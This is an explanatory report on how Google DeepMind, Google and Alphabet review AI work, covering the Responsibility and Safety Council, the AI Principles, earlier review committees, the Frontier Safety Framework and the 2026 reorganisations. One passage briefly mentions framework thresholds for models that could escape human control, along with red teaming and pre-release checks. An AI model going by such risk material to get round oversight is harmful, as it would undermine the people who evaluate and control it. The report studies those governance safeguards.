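# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and how Google and Alphabet govern AI

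## What is the Responsibility and Safety Council?

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is an internal group that reviews the work of Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, against public standards called the AI Principles. The council sits within Google DeepMind, the lowest of three corporate levels, which does research and builds the Gemini models. Google, the next level up, runs Search, YouTube and a cloud business. Alphabet, the listed parent company, owns Google, and its board of directors answers to shareholders.

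The levels are easy to confuse because the same people hold posts at more than one of them. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis, the co-founder who had run the laboratory until then, would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and remained Google's chief AI architect. The RSC belongs to the laboratory, and Google has its own reviewers. In 2023 these included a central team for ethical reviews before launch and a Responsible AI Council, with senior executives on it, for novel and high-risk issues, according to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government.

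### Remit and chairs

According to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* (March 2026 version), the RSC evaluates the laboratory's "research, projects and collaborations" against the AI Principles and advises research and product teams on the work with the highest impact. Its remit therefore goes beyond checking products before release and includes partnerships with outside bodies and research that never becomes a product. Nearly the same sentence appears in Belias (2024), *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, a set of Google DeepMind slides from eighteen months earlier.

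The fullest account of the procedure dates from September 2023, when Google DeepMind described its safety practices at the request of the UK government, ahead of the country's AI Safety Summit. The process it described begins below the council, with a team named Responsible Development and Innovation. The team works with researchers who propose to build or update a model, and looks for ethical and safety risks. If it finds any, it and the developers carry out a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment. The assessment covers the specific risks and benefits, how they might arise and what the developers intend to do about them, and the teams update it as the model develops. Evaluations of the model supply further evidence. In 2023 the evaluations already in use for language models covered content safety and fairness, while tests for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks,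 were still in development. Internal teams also ran held-out tests, which developers do not use to improve their models, to inform the laboratory's governance bodies.

The council uses this material to recommend whether development or deployment should proceed, and on what conditions. In 2023, its members were a rotating group of senior leaders meant to represent the laboratory's various teams and functions. The developers worked on safeguards alongside the council's sessions. Google DeepMind cited SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images that it launched in August 2023, as an example of a safeguard the council helped prompt.

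The March 2026 web page names Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility, as the council's two co-chairs. Ibrahim's title was already out of date, since she had become chief AI readiness officer in January 2026, according to Stackforce's career profile, *Lila Ibrahim*. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, confirmed in August that she held the new post and had stayed on through the change of leadership. The move may matter for the council because, as chief operating officer, Ibrahim oversaw ethics and responsibility, along with legal affairs, partnerships, communications and government relations, according to Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*. Google DeepMind does not appear to have said which of these duties she kept, or whether she remained co-chair after changing jobs.

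King's position is also unclear. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of the laboratory and into global affairs, its policy and lobbying organisation. King's title suggests that this was her team, but there seems to be no public information on whether she moved with it or still co-chairs the council. The March 2026 page is therefore the latest firm evidence that either person co-chaired the council.

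### Origins

The council predates both its current name and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2023 letter that the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so the first took place no later than October 2018. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging the Brain team of Google Research with DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, as Hassabis explained to staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*.

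The RSC is most likely an earlier committee under a new name. In September 2022, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. Its membership also rotated, and included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, security experts and policy staff. In June 2023, Ibrahim still referred to an internal review committee in an interview for TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). By October, the company was using the name RSC.

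There is good evidence that the committee became the council, though Google DeepMind does not seem to have said so outright. The two remits match almost word for word, and the claim of five years of meetings makes sense only if it includes meetings from before the merger. If so, the committee was renamed in 2023, and its reviews began no later than 2018.

DeepMind had earlier ethics bodies, but none is clearly a predecessor of the council. In February 2016 it set up an independent panel of nine experts to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. By October 2017 it also had an internal ethics board. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that this board dealt with questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company then estimated was ten to thirty years away. Quartz's other group was DeepMind Ethics & Society, a new unit that would conduct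 and fund research with advice from outside fellows (DeepMind, 2017). Neither the panel nor the research unit was responsible for reviewing projects across the laboratory, and too little is known about the internal board to connect it with the council.

### The AI Principles

The council does not write the standard that it applies. Google does, and it first published the AI Principles in 2018. The original text had two parts. One set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high standards of scientific excellence, and go to uses that accord with the other six. The second part listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

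- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms;
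- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The first item always required weighing benefits against risks. The other three were closer to prohibitions, so a reviewer who concluded that a project was a weapon did not need to consider how useful it might be.

Google rewrote the principles in February 2025, dropping the list and any mention of weapons or surveillance. The current version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It commits Google to models and applications whose likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It still refers to international law and human rights, with which human oversight and due diligence should align the work.

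Google changed the council's test at the company level, without having to alter the council itself. In 2024, a member who objected to a weapons project could point to a line that excluded it. Today, a member with the same objection has to argue that the project's benefits don't justify its risks, or that it conflicts with international law. These arguments may well succeed, but they depend more on the judgement of the members present.

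DeepMind used to have its own principles. The 2022 committee worked with a set of Operating Principles, which Kavukcuoglu and colleagues called consistent with Google's. They listed six commitments, including sharing knowledge responsibly and diversity, equity and inclusion, and repeated Google's four exclusions. The laboratory's 2026 description of the RSC refers only to Google's AI Principles, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have said whether the Operating Principles are still in force. If they are, the laboratory may still ban weapons work, even though Google removed that ban from its company-wide principles.

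### A worked example: AlphaFold

The best-documented review, of AlphaFold, took place under the committee's old name. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. In 2020, DeepMind was preparing to enter it in CASP, a biennial contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have only just discovered. Staff saw that AlphaFold might succeed, and began to ask how it could then speed up research, what unintended consequences it might have, and how DeepMind should share it.

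Many of these questions lay outside the company's expertise, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. The worry about misuse was reasonable. In its report on the release of AlphaFold's database, TIME recalled that researchers at a drug discovery company had found that small changes to their own algorithm could make it generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX. DeepMind was initially cautious about both accidental and deliberate harm. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the discussions made it clearer that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because there were so many practical barriers, though future advances would need their own careful evaluation. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free and widespread access.

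DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the outside experts it consulted persuaded it to keep them. They also persuaded it to show how confident the system was about each part of a structure, so that biologists could judge when to rely on a prediction and when to use another method. The experts also urged DeepMind to give hands-on support to underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases.

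The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open source code. With EMBL-EBI, a public European bioinformatics institute, it opened a free database that first covered every protein in the human body and later grew to more than 200 million structures. The database had 3D views that prominently labeled areas of high and low confidence. DeepMind also formed partnerships with research groups, including one working on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. By September 2022, people in more than 190 countries had used the database or the code, and the company knew of no misuse.

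This account is useful, but an interested party wrote it. Two of its five authors were Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, and Ibrahim, later named as the council's co-chair, and they chose to describe one of the company's greatest successes. The account credits the outside experts with the change of plan. The committee's own contribution is less clear. Its only recorded act is the endorsement at the end, and the account mentions no disagreement among its members and no option that it turned down. The account also describes AlphaFold as more complex than most of DeepMind's projects, so an ordinary review probably involves much less consultation than this one.

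### What Google DeepMind has not disclosed

Google DeepMind has named the council's two chairs but has not published the rest of its membership. It also has not said whether members vote or what happens when they disagree. The description of the meetings as fortnightly dates from 2022, and the 2023 letter says only that they are regular. There is no public count of the cases the council has reviewed, and no public list of any projects it has refused. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that reviewers regularly suggest areas of research "to change or slow", but they gave no example.

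The most important open question is whether the council can stop a project or only advise against it. The company says the council made "recommendations" in 2023, and its 2026 page describes the council as "advising and partnering". Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a separate group at the laboratory, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases, and it does not mention the RSC. This suggests that the council advises and other people decide, at least on model releases.

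However, a formal veto may matter less than it seems, because the council consists of senior leaders and a research team might find it hard to ignore their advice not to proceed with a project. Settling the point would require a case in which a team wanted to go ahead and the council did not, and Google DeepMind has never described one.

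## Which other bodies at Google review AI work?

Google has checked AI projects against its AI Principles since 2018, under a system separate from Google DeepMind's council. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes this system most clearly. It sets out three tiers: specialists inside product teams, dedicated review bodies, and a committee of senior executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). Later annual reports describe the system differently and no longer name the ATRC, so the 2021 description may not match how the company works now.

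### The three tiers in 2021

Product teams reviewed AI work first. They had their own experts in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content.

The review bodies sat above them, and the most important was the central Responsible Innovation team. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018, after helping to write the AI Principles and leading user research in Trust and Safety, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team began with about six full-time employees. By 2021, Google counted hundreds of human rights specialists, ethicists, machine learning researchers and others across dozens of teams who helped colleagues apply the principles.

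Some parts of the company had their own reviewers. The Health Ethics Committee, which Google created in 2020, brought together experts in bioethics, clinical medicine, law, privacy and business to decide ethical questions about health products and research. A year later Google added an informal Health Ethics Cafe, where any employee could raise a question at any stage of a project. The cafe passed its hardest cases to the committee. A Privacy Advisory Council reviewed every project for privacy concerns, whether or not it involved AI.

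Google Cloud had two committees. One reviewed the products that Cloud's AI division built. It assessed a product's possible benefits and harms under each principle, discussed them in a live meeting and produced a plan for making the product comply with the principles. The other reviewed early-stage deals with customers who wanted custom AI that went beyond Cloud's standard products. Its four members, all senior executives, could make a decision only if they all agreed.

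Both Cloud committees reviewed credit scoring. In 2019 the product committee considered whether Cloud should sell a tool for assessing creditworthiness. It concluded that a product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, and reaffirmed that decision in mid-2020. The deal committee, meanwhile, rejected many proposals for custom systems of the same kind. Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks, and the pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 report. This is one of the clearest refusals Google has described, and its account doesn't mention the ATRC.

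### What sent a case upward

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) explains the procedure in more detail. Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. The central team also searched upcoming research and customer deals for risky projects that needed a formal review. Reviewers went through the principles one by one, looked for precedents and, when necessary, consulted specialists on how to reduce the risks. The project team then changed its plans, and leaders signed off on the agreed safeguards.

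According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), most reviews ended in approval for launch as long as the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. In early 2020, for example, reviewers considered a paper on attacks against a system for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley had identified five kinds of attack. Publishing them could help people evade detectors, but it could also help others build better ones. The reviewers approved the paper, but Google withheld the model that the researchers had used.

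Across the three reports, Google says a case could go to the executives because it raised difficult issues affecting several products, involved technology so new that the decision would set a precedent, or needed an urgent ruling. Google mentions no fixed threshold, such as model size or number of users, so much must have depended on the central team recognising when a question was too big for it to decide.

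The executives could require significant changes to a project or stop it, which is more power than Google DeepMind has ever said the RSC has. Their decisions could also become case studies for later reviews. In 2020 Google called them only "a senior council of Google executives". The council was almost certainly the ATRC, since Google gave the ATRC the same role a year later and credited it with a decision made in 2018.

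### The ATRC's decisions

The ATRC was a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. Google's annual reports describe only a few of its decisions. The earliest followed a 2018 proposal from Cloud's product reviewers that Google should not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through important technical and policy questions. The ATRC agreed and advised Cloud to focus on narrow uses.

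One narrow use was Celebrity Recognition, which helps media companies find famous people in their archives. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses. BSR warned that customers might use the service for surveillance. On its advice, Cloud adopted a narrow definition of "celebrity", allowed only vetted customers to use the service and only on professionally produced content, and gave celebrities a way to opt out. Customers could not add faces, even for private use. Cloud then sought the ATRC's approval and released the service.

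After reviewers escalated several separate text-to-speech projects, the council of executives set a policy for the whole company, which could also settle cases that reviewers had not yet seen. The policy included a decision not to release text-to-speech models as open source, because people might misuse them.

The ATRC is easy to confuse with the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a panel of outside experts meant to advise Google, which the company announced in late March 2019. Employees petitioned against one of its members, Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the panel a little over a week after announcing it. The ATRC consisted of Google's own executives and could decide what the company did. It was older than ATEAC and was still making decisions three years later.

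### Language models and LaMDA

In 2021 the ATRC considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Gemini. It ruled that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. The ruling, at least as Google summarised it, set no standard for how accurate or safe a model had to be and left that judgement to the reviewers.

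LaMDA, for example, a model that Google built for open-ended conversation, had gone through eleven separate AI Principles reviews by the time of the 2022 report. Google's cautious approach also included research and testing of the model's quality, safety and factual grounding. Google was concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. It let outsiders try LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, a website for experimental applications.

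Google did not publish a list of the eleven reviews, but it said that some launches, including AI Test Kitchen, needed several. This suggests that reviewers assessed LaMDA again as Google found new uses for it, rather than approving it once for every use.

The ATRC itself completed two reviews of LaMDA in 2022, and it is unclear whether these count towards the eleven. It decided that careful development, testing and guardrails should take priority over releasing the technology quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023, at first running on a version of LaMDA. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company tested Bard extensively before launch and released it gradually. The report does not say whether the ATRC approved Bard, which would be the best test of how much the council's caution influenced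 Google after a competitor had released a chatbot first.

Google's approach to image generators changed over the same period. In 2022 it decided not to release Imagen, a text-to-image model, partly because the model reproduced social stereotypes. Reviewers had also recognised the danger of deepfakes, and early internal tests blocked all images of people. Researchers loosened the rule after testing a realistic-face filter on 20,000 synthetic faces. A year later, Google described weighing the risk of deepfakes against the value of realistic images of people to small businesses and creators. It chose to make the technology available, with strict testing and safety filters.

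Under the framework that the central team adopted in 2022, reviewers estimated how severe, likely and frequent a harm would be. They also considered the harm of not launching, for example if a medical tool never reached the patients who needed it. This is reasonable, but it means that the outcome could change if Google judged the benefits differently, even if the risks stayed the same.

### The research organisation

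Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology (RAI-HCT) was a separate organisation from the Responsible Innovation team, which ran the reviews. RAI-HCT did research, built tools and advised product teams. Google does not describe it as having power to approve or block a launch.

RAI-HCT probably began with a reorganisation in February 2021, when Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Two months earlier, Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI research team, had left acrimoniously. Later in 2021, Google described RAI-HCT as a consolidation of dozens of research and technical teams, growing to 200 experts.

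RAI-HCT's work differed from a review. In June 2022, for example, it introduced the Product Maturity Model Assessment inside Google. A product team filled in a long questionnaire about its machine learning models, and the assessment rated how fully the team followed current good practice. A dashboard showed what the team needed to do to reach the next level. Google presented the assessment as a way for teams to improve and did not say that a low score would prevent a launch.

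The two organisations overlapped in practice. Researchers often tested a model for errors and harms early in its development, alongside the central team's reviews. The central team also had its own testers, called ProFair, who looked for unfair bias in products. A product team might therefore hear from both groups about the same problem, but only the central team conducted AI Principles reviews.

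### Reorganisations from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called this a milestone that would make governance more centralised across its products. The team's new risk framework borrowed from the compliance office and from enterprise risk management, the company's general system for handling business risks.

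By the end of 2023, Google was folding AI reviews further into enterprise risk management and working to "integrate and expand" much of the AI Principles work across different functions. The workload may have been one reason. The number of reviews more than doubled that year, to over 500, mostly because product teams were adding generative AI. Google said it reviewed every generative AI project. It also began using a single pre-launch process to check early designs against the principles, existing law and expected legislation.

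Early in 2024, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team and moving most of its members to Trust and Safety, where the team's founder had worked before setting it up. Google's annual reports do not describe the split. The only hint of it is that Laurie Richardson, the vice-president for Trust and Safety, signed the forewords to the 2025 and 2026 reports.

RAI-HCT's researchers went to Google DeepMind. In April 2024, Pichai told staff that Google would move the responsible AI teams in Google Research there, to bring them closer to the people building the models. This put them in the same organisation as the RSC but did not make them part of the council, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have said whether the council's work changed as a result. In 2026 Google moved a responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, but it is not clear how many of the former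 RAI-HCT staff were on it.

These moves separated the people who had reviewed products from the researchers who had supplied many of their tools. That may have helped, since researchers close to a model can find its faults earlier. It also made it harder for outsiders to tell who was responsible, because no single team now had the central role that Responsible Innovation had in 2021.

### What the later reports leave out

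Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) uses the four headings of a US government framework for managing AI risk: govern, map, measure and manage. Instead of the three tiers, it describes requirements that models and applications must meet before and after launch. "Executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI study the test results and safeguards, then decide whether to launch. They also oversee the company's AI frameworks and policies. Both tasks resemble the ATRC's, but Google does not say how many reviewers there are or whether they form a standing committee.

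The change over six reports is easiest to see side by side.

| Report | Who carried out reviews | Who made senior decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A central team, with extra processes in areas such as Cloud | An unnamed senior council of executives |
| 2021 | Responsible Innovation and specialised committees, above experts in product teams | The ATRC |
| 2022 | The same layers, with the central team now in the compliance office | The ATRC |
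| 2023 | Central and product-area teams, increasingly within enterprise risk management | "Senior-management oversight", with no body named |
| 2025 | Unnamed teams applying launch requirements | Executive reviewers |
| 2026 | Central risk experts and several launch forums | The Launch Review forum for models; no single body named for applications |

The 2022 report seems to be the last in the series that names the ATRC. Google may have since abolished the council, renamed it or stopped writing about it, and no public announcement settles the question. Omission from a report is weak evidence that a council no longer exists. Google left the RSC out of the governance passage of its February 2026 report, but Google DeepMind's website still described the RSC in March.

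The 2025 report probably refers to the RSC, though not by name. For AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein model that can also predict how molecules interact, Google describes an ethics and safety assessment done with outside experts. "A council of senior internal experts" in AI responsibility and safety then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback. This closely matches the procedure Google DeepMind set out in 2023. As in the account of the original AlphaFold, the council's part comes near the end, and Google does not say what the council changed.

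An executive body at Google is sometimes called the "AI Responsibility Council", but the governance sections of Google's annual reports do not use that name. The closest name from the company is the *Responsible AI Council*, which appears in Google DeepMind's 2023 letter. That council's senior membership and remit closely resemble the ATRC's, so it could be the ATRC under a new name or its replacement, but Google has not confirmed either.

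### Is there a formal line from the RSC to the ATRC?

None of Google's annual reports appears to describe a way for the RSC to refer a case to the ATRC. This is partly because of timing. Google mentioned the ATRC in 2021 and 2022, when DeepMind was still a separate Alphabet company with its own review committee. By 2023, when that committee was using the name RSC, Google's annual reports no longer mentioned the ATRC.

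It is a guess that the RSC sent the laboratory's hardest cases up to the ATRC. Doing so would have been sensible, especially when a model was about to enter several Google products, because the ATRC existed so that Google's executives could decide such cases. Staff who came from Google Brain in the 2023 merger had also worked under Google's review system and would have known how to escalate a problem.

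## How does a Google DeepMind decision reach Alphabet's leadership?

Google has explained in some detail how a new Gemini model gets from its first tests to the Launch Review forum, the group within Google DeepMind that approves releases. But it has said very little about what happens when a decision needs to go higher. Such a decision would most likely go to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Outsiders have to infer the route from reporting lines, which Google changed in August 2026.

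### From first tests to release

Google tests its models with automated evaluations and red teaming, in which specialists try to misuse a model as an attacker would. Google reported in February 2026 that one of its red teams had completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. For Gemini 3, the company also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

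Google DeepMind assesses the most severe risks separately, under its Frontier Safety Framework. The latest version it listed in July was 3.1, from April 2026. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. It also covers models that could greatly accelerate AI research or escape human control. Google DeepMind has set at least one threshold in each area. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to create a path to severe harm. Version 3.1 added some lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

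Suppose a new Gemini model is unusually good at hacking. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) normally requires staff to assess it against the critical levels before its first release outside Google. They run tests called early warning evaluations, and give the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect what users could eventually get it to do. They also set an alert threshold a little below the critical level, because a model might otherwise cross that level before the next assessment. Later versions of the model get a lighter check, and need a full assessment only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the original case for release.

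If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use. But if staff conclude that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold instead.

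Staff then assess the risk that remains. If the model has reached a critical level, they also prepare a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google cannot release the model until an "appropriate governance function" agrees that the risk is acceptable. For models that could accelerate AI research or escape control, the same rule applies to high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

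The people who make this decision have wide discretion. For example, they may consider that a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, so Google's release would add little risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and wants them to balance safety with innovation. It therefore matters who these people are, but the framework does not identify them.

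They are probably the members of the Launch Review forum, although Google does not appear to have confirmed this or published a list of members. After the forum approves a Gemini model, applications built on it go through their own risk reviews and launch forums before they reach the public.

### Which councils review a response plan?

Google DeepMind named the reviewers in only one of the framework's four versions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that response plans would need approval from bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, the RSC and/or Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

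The AGI Safety Council had the clearest role, because it would also periodically check how the company was carrying out the framework. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described it as a group led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, that analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The Trust & Compliance Council is the only body above the laboratory named in any version of the framework. Google seems to have said almost nothing else about it in public. There is no evidence that it is the same as the Trust and Safety team, despite the similar names.

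Under this wording, the RSC is one of the bodies that can approve a plan, and presumably reject one, although the company otherwise describes it only as an adviser. However, "such as" and "and/or" left Google DeepMind free to use any of the three councils or a different body. The RSC may never have used this power.

All three names disappeared seven months later, in version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

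| Version | Who approves a response plan | Who clears a release | Pausing work on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not stated | Not stated | An option if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, RSC and/or Trust & Compliance Council | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | A possible part of the response plan |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Not stated | "Appropriate governance function" | Not mentioned |
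| 3.1 (April 2026) | Not stated | "Appropriate governance function" | Not mentioned |

The last column may matter as much as the names. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reached the thresholds before its safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The two latest versions don't explicitly mention a pause, but release still depends on an acceptable level of risk, and so to some extent does further development.

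The councils may be doing the same work as before, and the laboratory's website still listed the RSC six months later. Leaving out the councils' names lets Google reorganise its committees without rewriting the document, but outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of AI companies' policies, still quoted version 2.0 on this point two months after Google DeepMind replaced it.

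OpenAI has been more specific about its process. According to the same comparison, its board's safety committee receives information about decisions and can reverse them. Management can also override an internal group of safety advisers, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to remove. Critics know enough about OpenAI's arrangement to ask for a particular change, though it may be no safer than Google's.

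### What Google publishes under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they institute internal governance practices.

Google seems to rely on the Frontier Safety Framework to meet its legal obligations under SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate documents for this purpose, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.1 of the framework came out three and a half months after the law took effect and has a section on governance, which version 3.0 lacked. The law may well be the reason for the new section,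 although the framework's only reference to SB 53 is a link to Anthropic's compliance document.

The section is three sentences long. Google DeepMind says there that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but it does not describe those procedures. The GovAI analyst thought version 3.1 was an improvement overall, but objected that readers still could not tell who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

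According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and they can do so confidentially. California's government may therefore know more than the public does, but the summaries would not necessarily show who at Google had accepted the risk.

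### The step from the laboratory to Pichai

None of the framework's four versions sets a trigger or a deadline for taking a case to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or names an executive who must do it. Reaching the alert threshold triggers a response plan, but doesn't require anyone to tell Pichai. Google DeepMind has been clearer about when it would inform governments. It aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

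Tom Lue was Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance in February 2025, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Lue and Helen King, the RSC's co-chair, were among the leaders who oversaw the first version of the framework. But there is no public evidence that either of them had the job of taking disputed cases to Pichai.

A decision most likely reaches Alphabet's leadership through the ordinary management line. The Launch Review forum belongs to the laboratory, which Koray Kavukcuoglu runs, and he reports to Pichai. If the forum could not agree about a model, Kavukcuoglu could presumably settle the matter or take it to Pichai. This is an inference from the reporting lines, and Google has not described a case that took this route. Pichai almost certainly hears about every major Gemini release, because so many of Google's products depend on the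 models, but he may not be asked to rule on their risks.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders wanted some decisions to be made by people outside Google's management. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. Google appears never to have published the board's membership or decisions.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One of their ideas was a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they believed a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had rejected the request and ended the talks. If the founders had succeeded, a dispute about a dangerous model might have gone to people who did not answer to Google's chief executive. Instead, the laboratory stayed under Google's control,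 and the 2023 merger with Google Brain tied it more closely to Google's products.

The leadership change of August 2026 continued in the same direction. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice-president of Google DeepMind, without the title of chief executive that Demis Hassabis had held. According to the memos from Pichai and Hassabis, he oversees the development of Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and developers. One executive is therefore responsible for building the models, for delivering them to users and, at least on the organisation chart, for the forum that decides whether they are ready.

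When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months behind its original June launch target, and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). A late model puts pressure on everyone who could delay it further, including the people who review it. This doesn't show that Kavukcuoglu would overrule a safety concern. He has been at DeepMind for 13 years and helped write its account of the careful AlphaFold review.

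Hassabis's new position is harder to place because the memos do not state whom he reports to or whether the chair has any say over releases. As chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, he no longer handles day-to-day management, but he still advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on what he called "strategic and global AGI matters". Someone worried about a model could use him as an informal route to Pichai. He has spoken about the dangers of AGI for years, and Pichai would probably listen to him. However, this route would depend on his personal standing rather than a formal procedure, and it could disappear if he left.

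Some staff saw the change as a loss of independence. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They thought the laboratory's loss of its own chief executive meant that the rest of the company was partly absorbing it. One called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way. Three people cannot represent a laboratory of this size, but the reporting lines support their description.

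### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Later in August, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report the 90-person responsibility team's move to global affairs. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. No later report appears to confirm that the move went ahead on schedule.

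The team studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. It also tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This testing overlaps with the Frontier Safety Framework, so the team's results probably feed into Google DeepMind's pre-release assessments. If so, the move affects the evidence that the laboratory's decision-makers see, even if their powers stay the same.

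Staff objected because they feared their research would become less independent, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised the Journal's report. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to ask the right questions and detect threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, and Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would suffer and said it was bringing its responsibility teams closer together and "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

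The move is reasonable because testers who work for Kavukcuoglu may have to tell him that his own model isn't ready, while testers in another division don't depend on him for promotions or budgets. But global affairs staff have to defend Google to governments, and they may not welcome a finding that a regulator could use against the company. Google's ethics reviewers, the Responsible Innovation team, had already joined a compliance unit within global affairs in 2022, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Some of them feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google.

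Staff were worried about losing access to the people who build Gemini, but Google's reply was about bringing responsibility teams closer to one another. In 2024 Google had made the opposite move, bringing researchers into the laboratory so that they would be closer to those people, according to its *Building for our AI future*. Greater independence from the laboratory might be worth the distance if the team had guaranteed early access to models and a formal say in releases, but Google does not appear to have announced either.

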